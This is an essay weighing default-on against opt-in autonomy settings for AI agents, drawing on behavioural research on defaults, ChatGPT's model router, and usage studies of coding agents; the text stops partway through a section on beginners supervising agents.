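# The case against conservative defaults for AI agent features

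## What a default setting decides in an AI agent

A default is the setting that applies to a user who chooses nothing. Most software defaults, such as a font or a notification sound, matter little. Defaults matter more in an AI agent, which is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only when somebody follows it, whereas an agent can do harm directly, even while its user is away. The makers of agents therefore have to decide how much an agent may do before its user has stated a preference.

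Researchers don't agree on what counts as an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent products and declined to pick a definition. To be included, a product had to meet several criteria, among them being able to make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and have write access to a computer.

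The dispute over defaults concerns autonomy features, which let an agent act without a person deciding each action. An autonomy feature is opt-in if it stays off until the user switches it on, and default-on (or opt-out) if it stays on until the user switches it off. Under active choice there is no default, and the user must pick a setting before continuing. A conservative default either keeps the feature off or leaves it on but requires the user to approve each action. The user does this by answering an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse a single action.

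### Availability, access and approval

People who argue about whether autonomy should be "on by default" often have different settings in mind. Suppose an email assistant can read a mailbox, draft replies, send them and delete messages. Its maker has to choose defaults for availability (whether users have the assistant without turning it on), access (which data and tools it may use) and approval (whether it must ask before each action).

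*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates access from approval, using the terms "agency" and "autonomy". An agent's agency depends on the tools it has, and its autonomy is the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Neither term covers availability, since both describe an agent that is already running.

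Three imaginary versions of the email assistant show that its settings can be chosen independently. Alder is off until the user enables it. After that, it can read the whole mailbox and send and delete messages without approval prompts. Birch is on from the first day but has no tool for sending or deleting. It leaves drafts in a folder, and the user decides whether to send them. Cedar is also on from the first day and can read, draft, send and delete, but it shows an approval prompt before sending or deleting each message.

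Each maker could truthfully call its product cautious, but a user who never opens the settings page gets a different result from each. Alder gives her no help and exposes her to no risk. Birch writes drafts for her, and nothing reaches anyone else's inbox unless she sends it. Cedar gives her all the help but interrupts her repeatedly, and her protection depends on whether she reads the interruptions. A user who does go into Alder's settings can move in one click from no assistant to one that can empty his mailbox without asking, because the opt-in switch controls whether the assistant is turned on but not what it does afterward.

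One setting can also replace another. Birch cannot send, so it needs no prompt before sending. A maker who dislikes prompts can therefore narrow the agent's access instead, which spares the user interruptions but leaves the agent able to do less.

### The five user roles

An agent can require more or less human approval, and engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts five levels defined by Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter governance as the level rises.

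Feng and colleagues define each level by the role left to the user. To show that this role is a design decision, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and vary only the user's part in one task. The task is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The last column below applies these roles to the email assistant.

| Level and user's role | The research task | The email assistant |
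|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on request | The user writes; the assistant suggests wording |
| 2, collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis, and can take over any step | User and assistant split the inbox; the user can take back any reply |
| 3, consultant | The agent leads and asks which literature to explore; the user can pause it or request changes | The assistant works through the backlog and asks whom to answer first, and in what tone |
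| 4, approver | The agent stops only for a blocker, such as a login screen, or a consequential step | The assistant answers routine mail and stops before deleting a folder |
| 5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch | The assistant runs the mailbox; the user can read the log or shut it down |

In Feng and colleagues' scale, an "approver" hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, which is level four of five. A person who answers a prompt before every action is not an approver in this sense, because Feng and colleagues treat an agent that must consult its user before each action as one of low autonomy, however capable it is. A maker who cuts the prompts down to the important ones therefore moves the product a long way up the scale, even though the dialogue box looks the same. Feng and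 colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at this level, a problem that belongs to the later discussion of approval prompts. The term "consultant" can also be misread, because *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a rival scale on which the consultant, at level two, is the AI, not the user.

Feng also worked on the AI Agent Index, which applies the five levels to real products as of the end of 2025. Few of those products fit a single level. Staufer and colleagues place OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level two to level four, with approval required for sensitive steps such as a checkout. They put Comet, the browser agent of the search company Perplexity, at levels four to five because it carries on by itself once the user has started it. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval of actions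 by default, but an agent triggered by a change to a record can run in the background without approval. Breeze therefore has a conservative default for only some of its agents. The annotators based these placements on public documentation and some correspondence with the companies, and ran no experimental tests of how the agents behaved.

Staufer and colleagues also point out that a single chat window may now handle everything from answering a question to acting on the web, so users may not foresee which request will trigger a consequential action. A default in such a product can affect people who do not know they are using an autonomy feature.

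### Why defaults stick

The maker's choice matters more because users often don't change it. The textbook case is organ donation, where a form may ask people to tick a box either to become donors or to decline. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites sign-up rates close to 100% in countries where people are donors unless they decline, but far lower ones, in the tens of percent, where they have to opt in.

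Dinner and colleagues identify three reasons people tend to keep a default. The first is effort, since changing a setting takes work. The second is implied endorsement, since people tend to read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third is endowment, in which people come to treat the present setting as their own and judge any alternative by what they would lose. All three apply to an email assistant that ships with automatic sending switched off. Its user may never find the menu, may take "off" as a hint from the maker that the feature is unsafe, or may be so used to sending her own mail that she sees only the loss of control in switching it on. If the feature ships switched on, the same forces work toward keeping it on, and she may take "on" as an assurance of safety that the maker never gave.

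The best-known field evidence comes from pensions. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after their employer introduced automatic enrolment in its 401(k), the American workplace savings plan. Employees previously had to sign up, whereas new staff were now enrolled by the employer and could then leave. Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment, and Jachimowicz and colleagues put the gain at 50%.

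The study's other result is more useful for thinking about agents. A substantial fraction of the participants enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, although few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination themselves. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees' taking the default as investment advice. For these participants, the default determined how they saved as well as whether they did. By analogy, a maker who turns an agent on for everyone probably also decides, for many users, how much of the mailbox it can reach and when it asks for permission.

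Later work found that automatic enrolment increases pension saving less than earlier results suggested. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, across nine plans, it raises the long-run saving rate by only 0.6% of income. The estimate accounts for employees who change jobs, often before the employer's matching contributions are fully theirs, and who withdraw much of their balance when they leave. The number of accounts with an agent feature switched on is a poor measure of the feature's benefit, just as enrolment was a poor measure of saving.

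### How large the effect is, and how much it varies

Jachimowicz and colleagues looked beyond pensions, pooling 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which means the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. In the 38 datasets where people said yes or no, the opt-out version raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. Studies missing from the literature do not seem to have inflated the estimate. A standard correction for them raised it to 0.80, though the researchers advise caution about that test.

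The results varied very widely around the average. Opt-out raised uptake in 46 of the 58 datasets, made no significant difference in ten, and lowered it in two. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond sampling error, was about 98%. A company therefore can't reliably use the 27-point average to forecast the effect on its own product.

Some of the variation can be explained. Defaults had larger effects in consumer decisions, where most agent settings would fall, and smaller ones in environmental decisions. Two trained coders also rated how much each study's design involved endorsement, effort and endowment. Effects were larger in studies rated higher on endorsement or endowment. Surprisingly, this was not true of effort, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution against reading much into that result because the ratings were rough and the studies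 seldom varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary this difficulty. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. With all these factors in the model, I² was still about 92%, so most of the differences between studies remain unexplained.

Time may also matter, though the meta-analysis did not test it. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one of them preregistered and with a nationally representative sample, on defaults that favoured a desired action. The defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or no effect when they had longer. If the same holds for AI agent settings, which the experiments did not study, a default may influence someone clicking quickly through a new assistant's setup screens to get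 to their mailbox more than someone who later sits down to review the settings.

The meta-analysis has two further limits. Its literature search ended in May 2017, before the present kind of agent existed. It also left out comparisons with active choice, so its 27-point figure is the difference between opt-in and opt-out, and doesn't show what would happen if the setup screen made everyone choose. Trust may matter too, since Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, and users' trust in AI companies probably varies. On this evidence, the choice of default will probably change what many users end up with, but the findings are too varied to show by how much.

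### The dispute in outline

Four arguments run against the conservative default, and much of the evidence for them comes from companies that sell agents.

- **Unused capability.** Because many people keep whatever setting they are given, an autonomy feature that starts off goes unused by people it would have helped.
- **Sophisticated users.** Those who find the switch and know what it does are mostly the technically confident, so opt-in gives them the gains and leaves the others behind.
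- **Paternalism.** How much risk to take with one's own mailbox, files or money is for the user to decide, and a maker who ships the feature off has partly decided it already.
- **Unread prompts.** People who must approve every action soon approve without reading, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue, so the prompts cost time and protect very little.

The safety case for conservative defaults, by contrast, is that an agent acting alone can do damage that its user didn't foresee and can't undo, and that some of this damage can affect people who never chose its settings. On this view, an agent should act alone only after somebody has deliberately decided to let it.

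## The argument that opt-in leaves useful capabilities unused

Suppose an email assistant ships with automatic replies switched off. One user could save an hour a week by switching them on, but she never opens the settings page and keeps answering every email herself. Critics of conservative defaults think a great many users are like her. Their argument has three premises: most people keep the default, many who never switch the feature on would benefit from it, and their loss is real even though nobody reports it.

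The point about reporting needs the least evidence. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, its owner complains and a journalist may write about it, but people don't complain about an hour they never knew an agent could have saved them. A company that sets defaults in response to complaints will therefore tend to be too cautious. But nobody has measured how much benefit people miss when agents stay off, and companies that sell agents have an interest in believing it is large. The amount depends on how many people a default keeps from using a feature and how much they would have gained from it.

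### The GPT-5 router

ChatGPT provides the clearest natural experiment on AI defaults. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which helps with hard questions but makes them slower and more expensive to run. ChatGPT users who wanted one used to pick it from a menu. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that analysed each query and sent it to either a fast, cheap model or a reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, most users did not know that ChatGPT offered models with different abilities, and even those who did often couldn't tell which one suited a question.

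Use of reasoning models rose quickly. On 10 August the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the share of free users who used one on a given day had gone from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the paid Plus plan from 7% to 24%. Willison concluded from the figures that few people had ever used the old menu to upgrade.

The router also annoyed some users, who found it opaque and unreliable, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, an older model that many relied on, without warning. Others suspected OpenAI of steering expensive questions towards cheap models. Anand Chowdhary, cofounder of an AI sales company, said in Fortune (2025), "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, said it had fixed the faulty routing, and let people choose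 between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. They would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said the change was meant "to maximize choice". But according to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED report, an unnamed source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Cost also mattered, since reasoning models were more expensive per query. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treated the change as a way to save money that relied on free users not checking which model they had.

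Free users still have to ask for reasoning. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that they could reach a small reasoning model, GPT-5.4 mini, through a "Thinking" entry in the plus-sign menu. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published in August, the company promised them a more visible Think button. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that Think runs on Luna, the small model that free users already have by default, rather than on the larger Sol. Pressing the button makes Luna take longer over the question. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers too, except where ChatGPT switches for safety reasons. Thirteen months after the router's launch, people on all of ChatGPT's individual plans were again choosing when to use more reasoning.

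### What the router figures can support

Free users' daily use of reasoning models rose at least sevenfold, and Plus subscribers' use more than tripled. So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds about reasoning models in the same few days, so the default must have caused much of the increase. Its effect is hard to isolate, however, because GPT-5 was new and heavily publicised, and OpenAI first cut and later raised the amount of reasoning that paying customers could use.

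Altman's figures also don't measure acceptance. A free user counted toward the 7% if the router sent one of her questions to a reasoning model that day, even if she didn't notice. The pension savers in the previous section, by contrast, could check their payslips and leave the plan.

The figures also don't show that people got better answers. If WIRED's source was right, some of them disliked the wait enough to use ChatGPT less. The Decoder blames habit, arguing that people have learned to expect faster to mean better and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise instead of giving in. That may be so, but someone who waits two minutes for a quick fact has lost time, however good the answer. OpenAI had a financial reason to end the router even if users were benefiting from it, so the withdrawal doesn't settle whether they were.

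Choosing a model is also much less risky than granting autonomy. The router controlled how long ChatGPT would think, and an error left the user with a wait or a poor answer. An agent that misjudges an action can send an email or delete a file by mistake. The episode is therefore good evidence that a default changes how much people use a capability, but almost no evidence about whether they should have an agent acting for them from the first day.

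### Defaults closer to autonomy

The code editor Cursor is a closer comparison. It began with Tab, a feature that completes code as the programmer types, and later added an agent that edits files and runs commands. According to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*, the agent became the default mode in February 2025. In March 2025, Cursor still had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users. It has since reached two agent users for every Tab user, a change the company credits to better models. Making a feature the default can introduce people to it, but they apparently also waited until the agent was good enough to be worth using.

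*The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), written by Cursor's president, describes a study of what happened when Cursor made its agent the default. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into a shared body of code, normally after colleagues review them. He compared organisations that had used Cursor since before the agent's release with organisations that did not use Cursor during the period. After the agent became the default, merged pull requests in the Cursor group rose by 39% relative to the trend in the other group. Programmers did not reverse significantly more of the merged changes, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

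These organisations got the agent when it became the default, so the result is more relevant than most. But the sample was small. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports 24 organisations with Cursor and eight without. Neither group had the agent as an opt-in feature, so the 39% combines the effect of having an agent with the effect of having it on by default. A maker choosing between opt-in and default-on needs to know the second effect alone.

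In two other products, many users have moved away from a cautious setting. ChatGPT's Health feature connects medical records and fitness data to the chatbot. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT can use this data without asking each time, though it still asks before a sensitive step such as emailing someone a training plan. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users to approve actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used bypass mode, in which the agent acts without any approval or automated check.

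Both companies present these numbers as support for a looser default. They partly support one, since the cautious setting evidently did not suit most of the people who had it, but they are also evidence against the premise that people keep default settings. The likely difference is that an approval prompt keeps interrupting users and offers a way out each time, whereas users don't see a feature that is off. Inertia probably has a stronger effect on whether people try an email assistant they have never seen than on whether they keep a setting that stops them twenty times a day.

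### Whether more use becomes more value

Even if a default leads many more people to use an agent, the argument holds only if they gain from it. Most of the evidence on whether they benefit concerns programmers, whose output is easy to count.

Anthropic has published the figure most directly about autonomy. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic says that among customers on its plans for companies and teams, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests), but it does not explain how it got the figure. Auto mode was opt-in until August 2026, so its users had chosen it, and they may well have already been busier or more skilled than their colleagues. That difference alone could produce the whole 25%. Even if auto mode did cause the increase, the gain went to people who wanted auto mode, and the case for turning it on by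 default depends on the people who would not have chosen it.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) made a more careful attempt in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026, using logs of who used two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Adopters merged roughly 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted through the four months. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and so sells one of the two products. They acknowledge the main weakness of their measure, that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, makes the same point more sharply, criticizing companies that count pull requests and never mention whether the product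 has got worse.

Randomised trials would avoid the problem of who chooses to adopt, but their results are mixed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite field experiments with results ranging from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant rise, as well as a study of 16 developers who took 19% longer with AI. Outside programming, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, meetings and documents that is not an agent in the sense used here. The trial covered 7,137 workers in 66 firms over six months, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. Workers who used Copilot spent two hours a week less on email, but the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks they did. Whether that is a gain depends on the measure used, since the saved time is worth having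 even if workers produce no more documents.

The largest study suggests that most of the extra activity does not lead to finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. They then measured how much each generation of tools added at successive stages of the work, including commits (saved bundles of code changes) and releases (versions of the software that the developer publishes).

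| Tools adopted | Commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +40% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer | +140% |
| The above, and agents that work on their own | +180% |

Compared with that 180% increase, the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The gains from agents that work alongside the developer also shrink at later stages, starting from lines of code, which come before commits. These agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

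Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains. Somebody has to review the code, merge it and decide what to publish, and more code does not reduce that work. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, where a low number means that one can hardly stand in for the other. A small calculation shows how strong a limit that is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 before AI arrives, and give them equal weight for the sake of illustration. Output is then

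(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%. However much the code grows, output rises by at most about 26%. Under these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, and only more human effort, or tools that also take over the later stages, can raise that maximum.

The researchers also found that new apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

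A 30% rise in releases would still be a large gain if it carried over to people who had the tools switched on by default. That is a little more plausible because the effects on coding activity were larger for less active developers, although those developers had adopted the tools too. The 30% reflects autocomplete, which raised releases by 10%, and agents that work beside a developer. It provides little evidence about the most autonomous agents because, according to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own.

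### Non-use as an informed preference

The main objection is that people who leave a feature off may have good reason to. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, point out that agents reduce the effort each step of a task takes but add a fixed amount of work, because the user has to explain the job and check the result. On a long task the saving can easily exceed that added work, but a three-line email may be quicker to write without the agent. A user whose inbox consists of such emails is right to leave the assistant off, and switching it on for her gains her nothing.

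Some of the people who decline know the tools well. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, which Atlassian cites, 76% did not plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, where a mistake can take a service offline. At Microsoft, engineers who had used GitHub's Copilot in their code editors were more likely than others to try the new command-line agent, with odds up to 83% higher. But once they had tried it, their odds of staying with it were 12 to 15% lower than those of engineers who had never used the older tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues defined staying as using the agent on at least five of the first 14 days. Perhaps these engineers already had most of what they needed. They had tried the agent before they dropped it, so it is hard to call their non-use a loss that a better default would have prevented.

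The reply is that such people are a minority of non-users, and that most have never considered the question. In the same Microsoft data, the strongest predictor of whether an engineer first tried the agent was whether colleagues were using it. The odds were 216% higher where more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks than where none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. Some of this could be because teammates do similar work, so an agent that suits one is likely to suit another. But the pattern looks more like engineers hearing about the agent from colleagues than like thousands of them separately judging it on its merits. The router example also supports this, since it is not credible that more than 99% of ChatGPT's free users had considered reasoning models and decided against them on any given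 day.

So people often leave features unused without making an informed choice, but that doesn't mean they would benefit from using them. Inertia also keeps people using features that are on by default, so if a developer turns an agent on for everyone, continued use doesn't prove that people like it. Better evidence would come from people who have tried the feature and can easily stop using it, as the Microsoft engineers could.

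The reply also supports less autonomy than its proponents usually want. People who don't know about a feature miss its benefits because they never encounter it, and a maker can introduce them to it without letting it act alone. Birch, the imaginary assistant that is on from the first day but only leaves drafts in a folder, would show the busy user described at the start of this section what she had been missing. The only step it doesn't take is sending the drafts. To justify sending by default, critics need evidence of what it adds when the drafts are already there. Their best evidence is the rise in commits from agents that work on their own, which has no matching figure for releases, and Anthropic's 25%, which compares people who chose auto mode with people who didn't.

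## The argument that opt-in favours sophisticated users

Suppose a programmer and the owner of a small shop get Alder, the imaginary email assistant that stays off until its user enables it, on the same day. The programmer reads release notes and finds the switch in the first week. She knows roughly what the assistant will do with her mailbox and is confident enough to let it try. The shop owner never opens the settings page, so the assistant stays off. A year later, the programmer has learned which jobs to hand over, so she will probably get more out of the next version too.

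Critics argue that conservative defaults create inequality between users as well as wasting their time. A user has to find a setting, understand it and trust it before switching it on. This takes skill and time, so the benefits of an opt-in feature go first to people who already have both. Critics add that these early users' lead grows as they improve with practice.

Lack of understanding does seem to be an obstacle. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a usability study in which people who had never used an AI agent tried Manus, Operator or both. Many were unsure what the agents could do, how much detail a request needed, and what they should be doing while the agent worked. They learned this only by trial and error, and their understanding remained incomplete and specific to the task they had tried. People like this would find it hard to judge from a settings page whether they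 wanted an agent.

### Experience and delegation in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that delegation grows with experience. It analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and from the company's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. On the API, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, such as a command to edit a file, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying material, so they had Anthropic's model Claude classify it and checked the results against internal data where they could.

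Manual approval was still Claude Code's default at the time. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and that this share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

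Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience, moving from checking each action in advance, which leaves little reason to interrupt later, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. On the API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones.

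These figures fit the critics' argument, but they don't show how much of the change came from learning. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication on 18 February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The difference is also one of degree, since beginners turned off all approval in one session out of five, despite the default, and the most experienced users still kept some approval in more than half of theirs.

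The study is also limited because Anthropic could analyse only its own models. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, and nearly half the tool calls on the API were for software engineering, so the data hardly represents users like the shopkeeper who never opened the settings page.

### Two claims of an overhang

Unequal delegation matters most if the people who delegate less could usefully delegate more. Anthropic argues that users in general could, because models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model, which suggests to Anthropic that existing models could already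 have done more. The company also cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

As Anthropic acknowledges, these numbers measure different things. METR's five hours is the time a human would need, and an agent may finish the same task much sooner. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, and few people would let an assistant run their mailbox unattended if it failed half the time.

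Run time is a weak measure of autonomy. A faster model, or an agent that splits its work among several subagents, finishes sooner without being less independent. A harder task makes the turn longer even if the user gives the agent no more freedom. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January.

Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So more autonomy can go together with better results, at least for Anthropic's employees. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more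 than people ask of them, though both companies, like Anthropic, sell AI.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) measures the gap between heavy and typical users in reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while reasoning. Among Plus subscribers, the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The heavy users used almost three times as many per message, so they evidently sent more messages too. Among paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search.

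heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* disputes what these figures mean. The German technology site objects that OpenAI treats heavy use of reasoning as if it were productivity, without showing that one causes the other. The 19% may have jobs in which there is no data to analyse. And OpenAI would itself be the main beneficiary of the increased use it recommends.

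Those objections are sound, and another bears directly on defaults. OpenAI limited the comparison to Plus subscribers because they all had "standardized and automatic access" to reasoning models. Automatic switching was still on for them, so nobody had to turn reasoning on to get any, although some of the heavy users probably also selected the Thinking mode by hand. The sevenfold gap therefore existed among people who paid the same price and had the feature on by default.

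### Price, need and training

A default can help people who would use a feature if they came across it, but not those who can't afford the product, have no work that suits it, or don't know how to direct it. Most studies of who uses agents don't separate these groups.

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, examined hundreds of millions of interactions with the Comet browser, whose agent can send email, book flights and make purchases. Five of the six researchers work for Perplexity, which makes Comet. People who got the browser at its launch on 9 July 2025 were twice as likely to use the agent as those who got the browser on 2 October, when it opened to everyone, and made nine times as many requests to the agent.

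Price and enthusiasm could explain much of what looks like the head start critics describe. The first group were subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and selected people from a waiting list, all of whom had spent some money or effort to get early access. They also had 15 weeks to use the agent before the data ended, compared with about three for the last group, which may explain part of the difference. Switching the agent on by default would not have helped anyone still waiting for the browser.

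Agent use also rises with income and education, though the evidence comes mainly from comparisons between countries. Yang and colleagues found strong correlations between agent use and a country's GDP per person and average years of schooling. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) lists studies of Claude and ChatGPT that found the same link with GDP, and warns that nearly all such research covers American platforms. National averages don't show whether richer or better-educated people within a country use agents more. In OpenAI's data, the Plus subscribers with the highest average use of reasoning were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. This doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI concedes that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, and that people who pay it there may be unusually heavy users.

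*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares occupations instead, using agent configurations on GitHub. Better-paid occupations had adopted agents more, but more educated ones had not. Occupations that require a bachelor's degree did not differ significantly from those that require high school at most, and those that require a master's or more had adopted agents less. Adoption depended more on whether current AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks than on its pay or education. The sample excludes people who don't use GitHub, including most of the people the critics worry about, but the results still suggest that many non-users have less use for an agent, which a default can't change.

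Differences in need probably explain part of the gap inside companies too. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap*, employees at the 95th percentile send six times as many ChatGPT messages as the median employee at the same companies, and 17 times as many about coding. All of them have access without paying for it, but a recruiter has little reason to ask about code.

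The effect of training is hardest to isolate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) treats OpenAI's workforce as a preview of agent use with few obstacles. Employees have no limits on how much AI they use, training is common, and colleagues share what works. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95% of the company's employees use plugins each week, compared with only 21% of weekly users at the tenth of customer firms that use AI most heavily. Plugins are packages that give an agent instructions for a particular workflow and can connect it to company data. OpenAI's employees have unlimited use, training and expert colleagues all at once, so the comparison can't show what any one of them contributes. It does suggest that employers could raise use a good deal without changing a default.

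A default should help people who haven't come across a capability. ChatGPT's router raised reasoning use proportionally more among free users than among Plus subscribers, but the gap in percentage points widened because the router also increased use among Plus subscribers, who already used reasoning more.

### Whether the lead compounds

George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI's programme for governments, makes the claim about compounding most strongly. Osborne (2026) warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that if the overhang keeps growing, a few countries will pull ahead in ways that "will be difficult to reverse". He gives no measurements of this process.

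According to OpenAI, firms in the top tenth by usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as firms in the middle tenth in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI says both groups have access to the same models, so unequal access to models does not explain the gap.

But OpenAI re-ranks the firms each month, so the leaders in June may not be the firms that led in January. The ratio shows that use became more unequal, which could happen without any firm building on an early lead. Agents also generate much more text than chats do, so a firm that moves its work from chat to agents rises in the ranking whether or not it gets more done. OpenAI calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value".

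An earlier edition, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, put the ratio at 3.5, up from 2 a year before. It defined the leading firms as those at the 95th percentile, so its figures can't be used as earlier points in the later series. It also found that the number of messages explained only 36% of the lead. OpenAI attributes most of the rest to richer and more complex use, as one would expect if skill mattered.

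Other figures in the June data fit the idea of a lasting lead less well. Since February, the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had grown 108-fold in companies' legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. Legal departments probably started from very small numbers, so they may still be far behind despite this faster growth. Use was also highest among early-career employees and lower among senior ones, so years of professional experience don't seem to be what gives people an advantage with agents.

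### Beginners and the skill of supervision

If Alder's maker turned it on for everyone so that the shopkeeper wasn't left out, the shopkeeper would get an assistant that could empty his mailbox on the first day, before he had learned how to supervise it. The best argument against turning features on by default to reduce inequality is that inexperienced users would take on the risk of autonomy before they had the skill to manage it.

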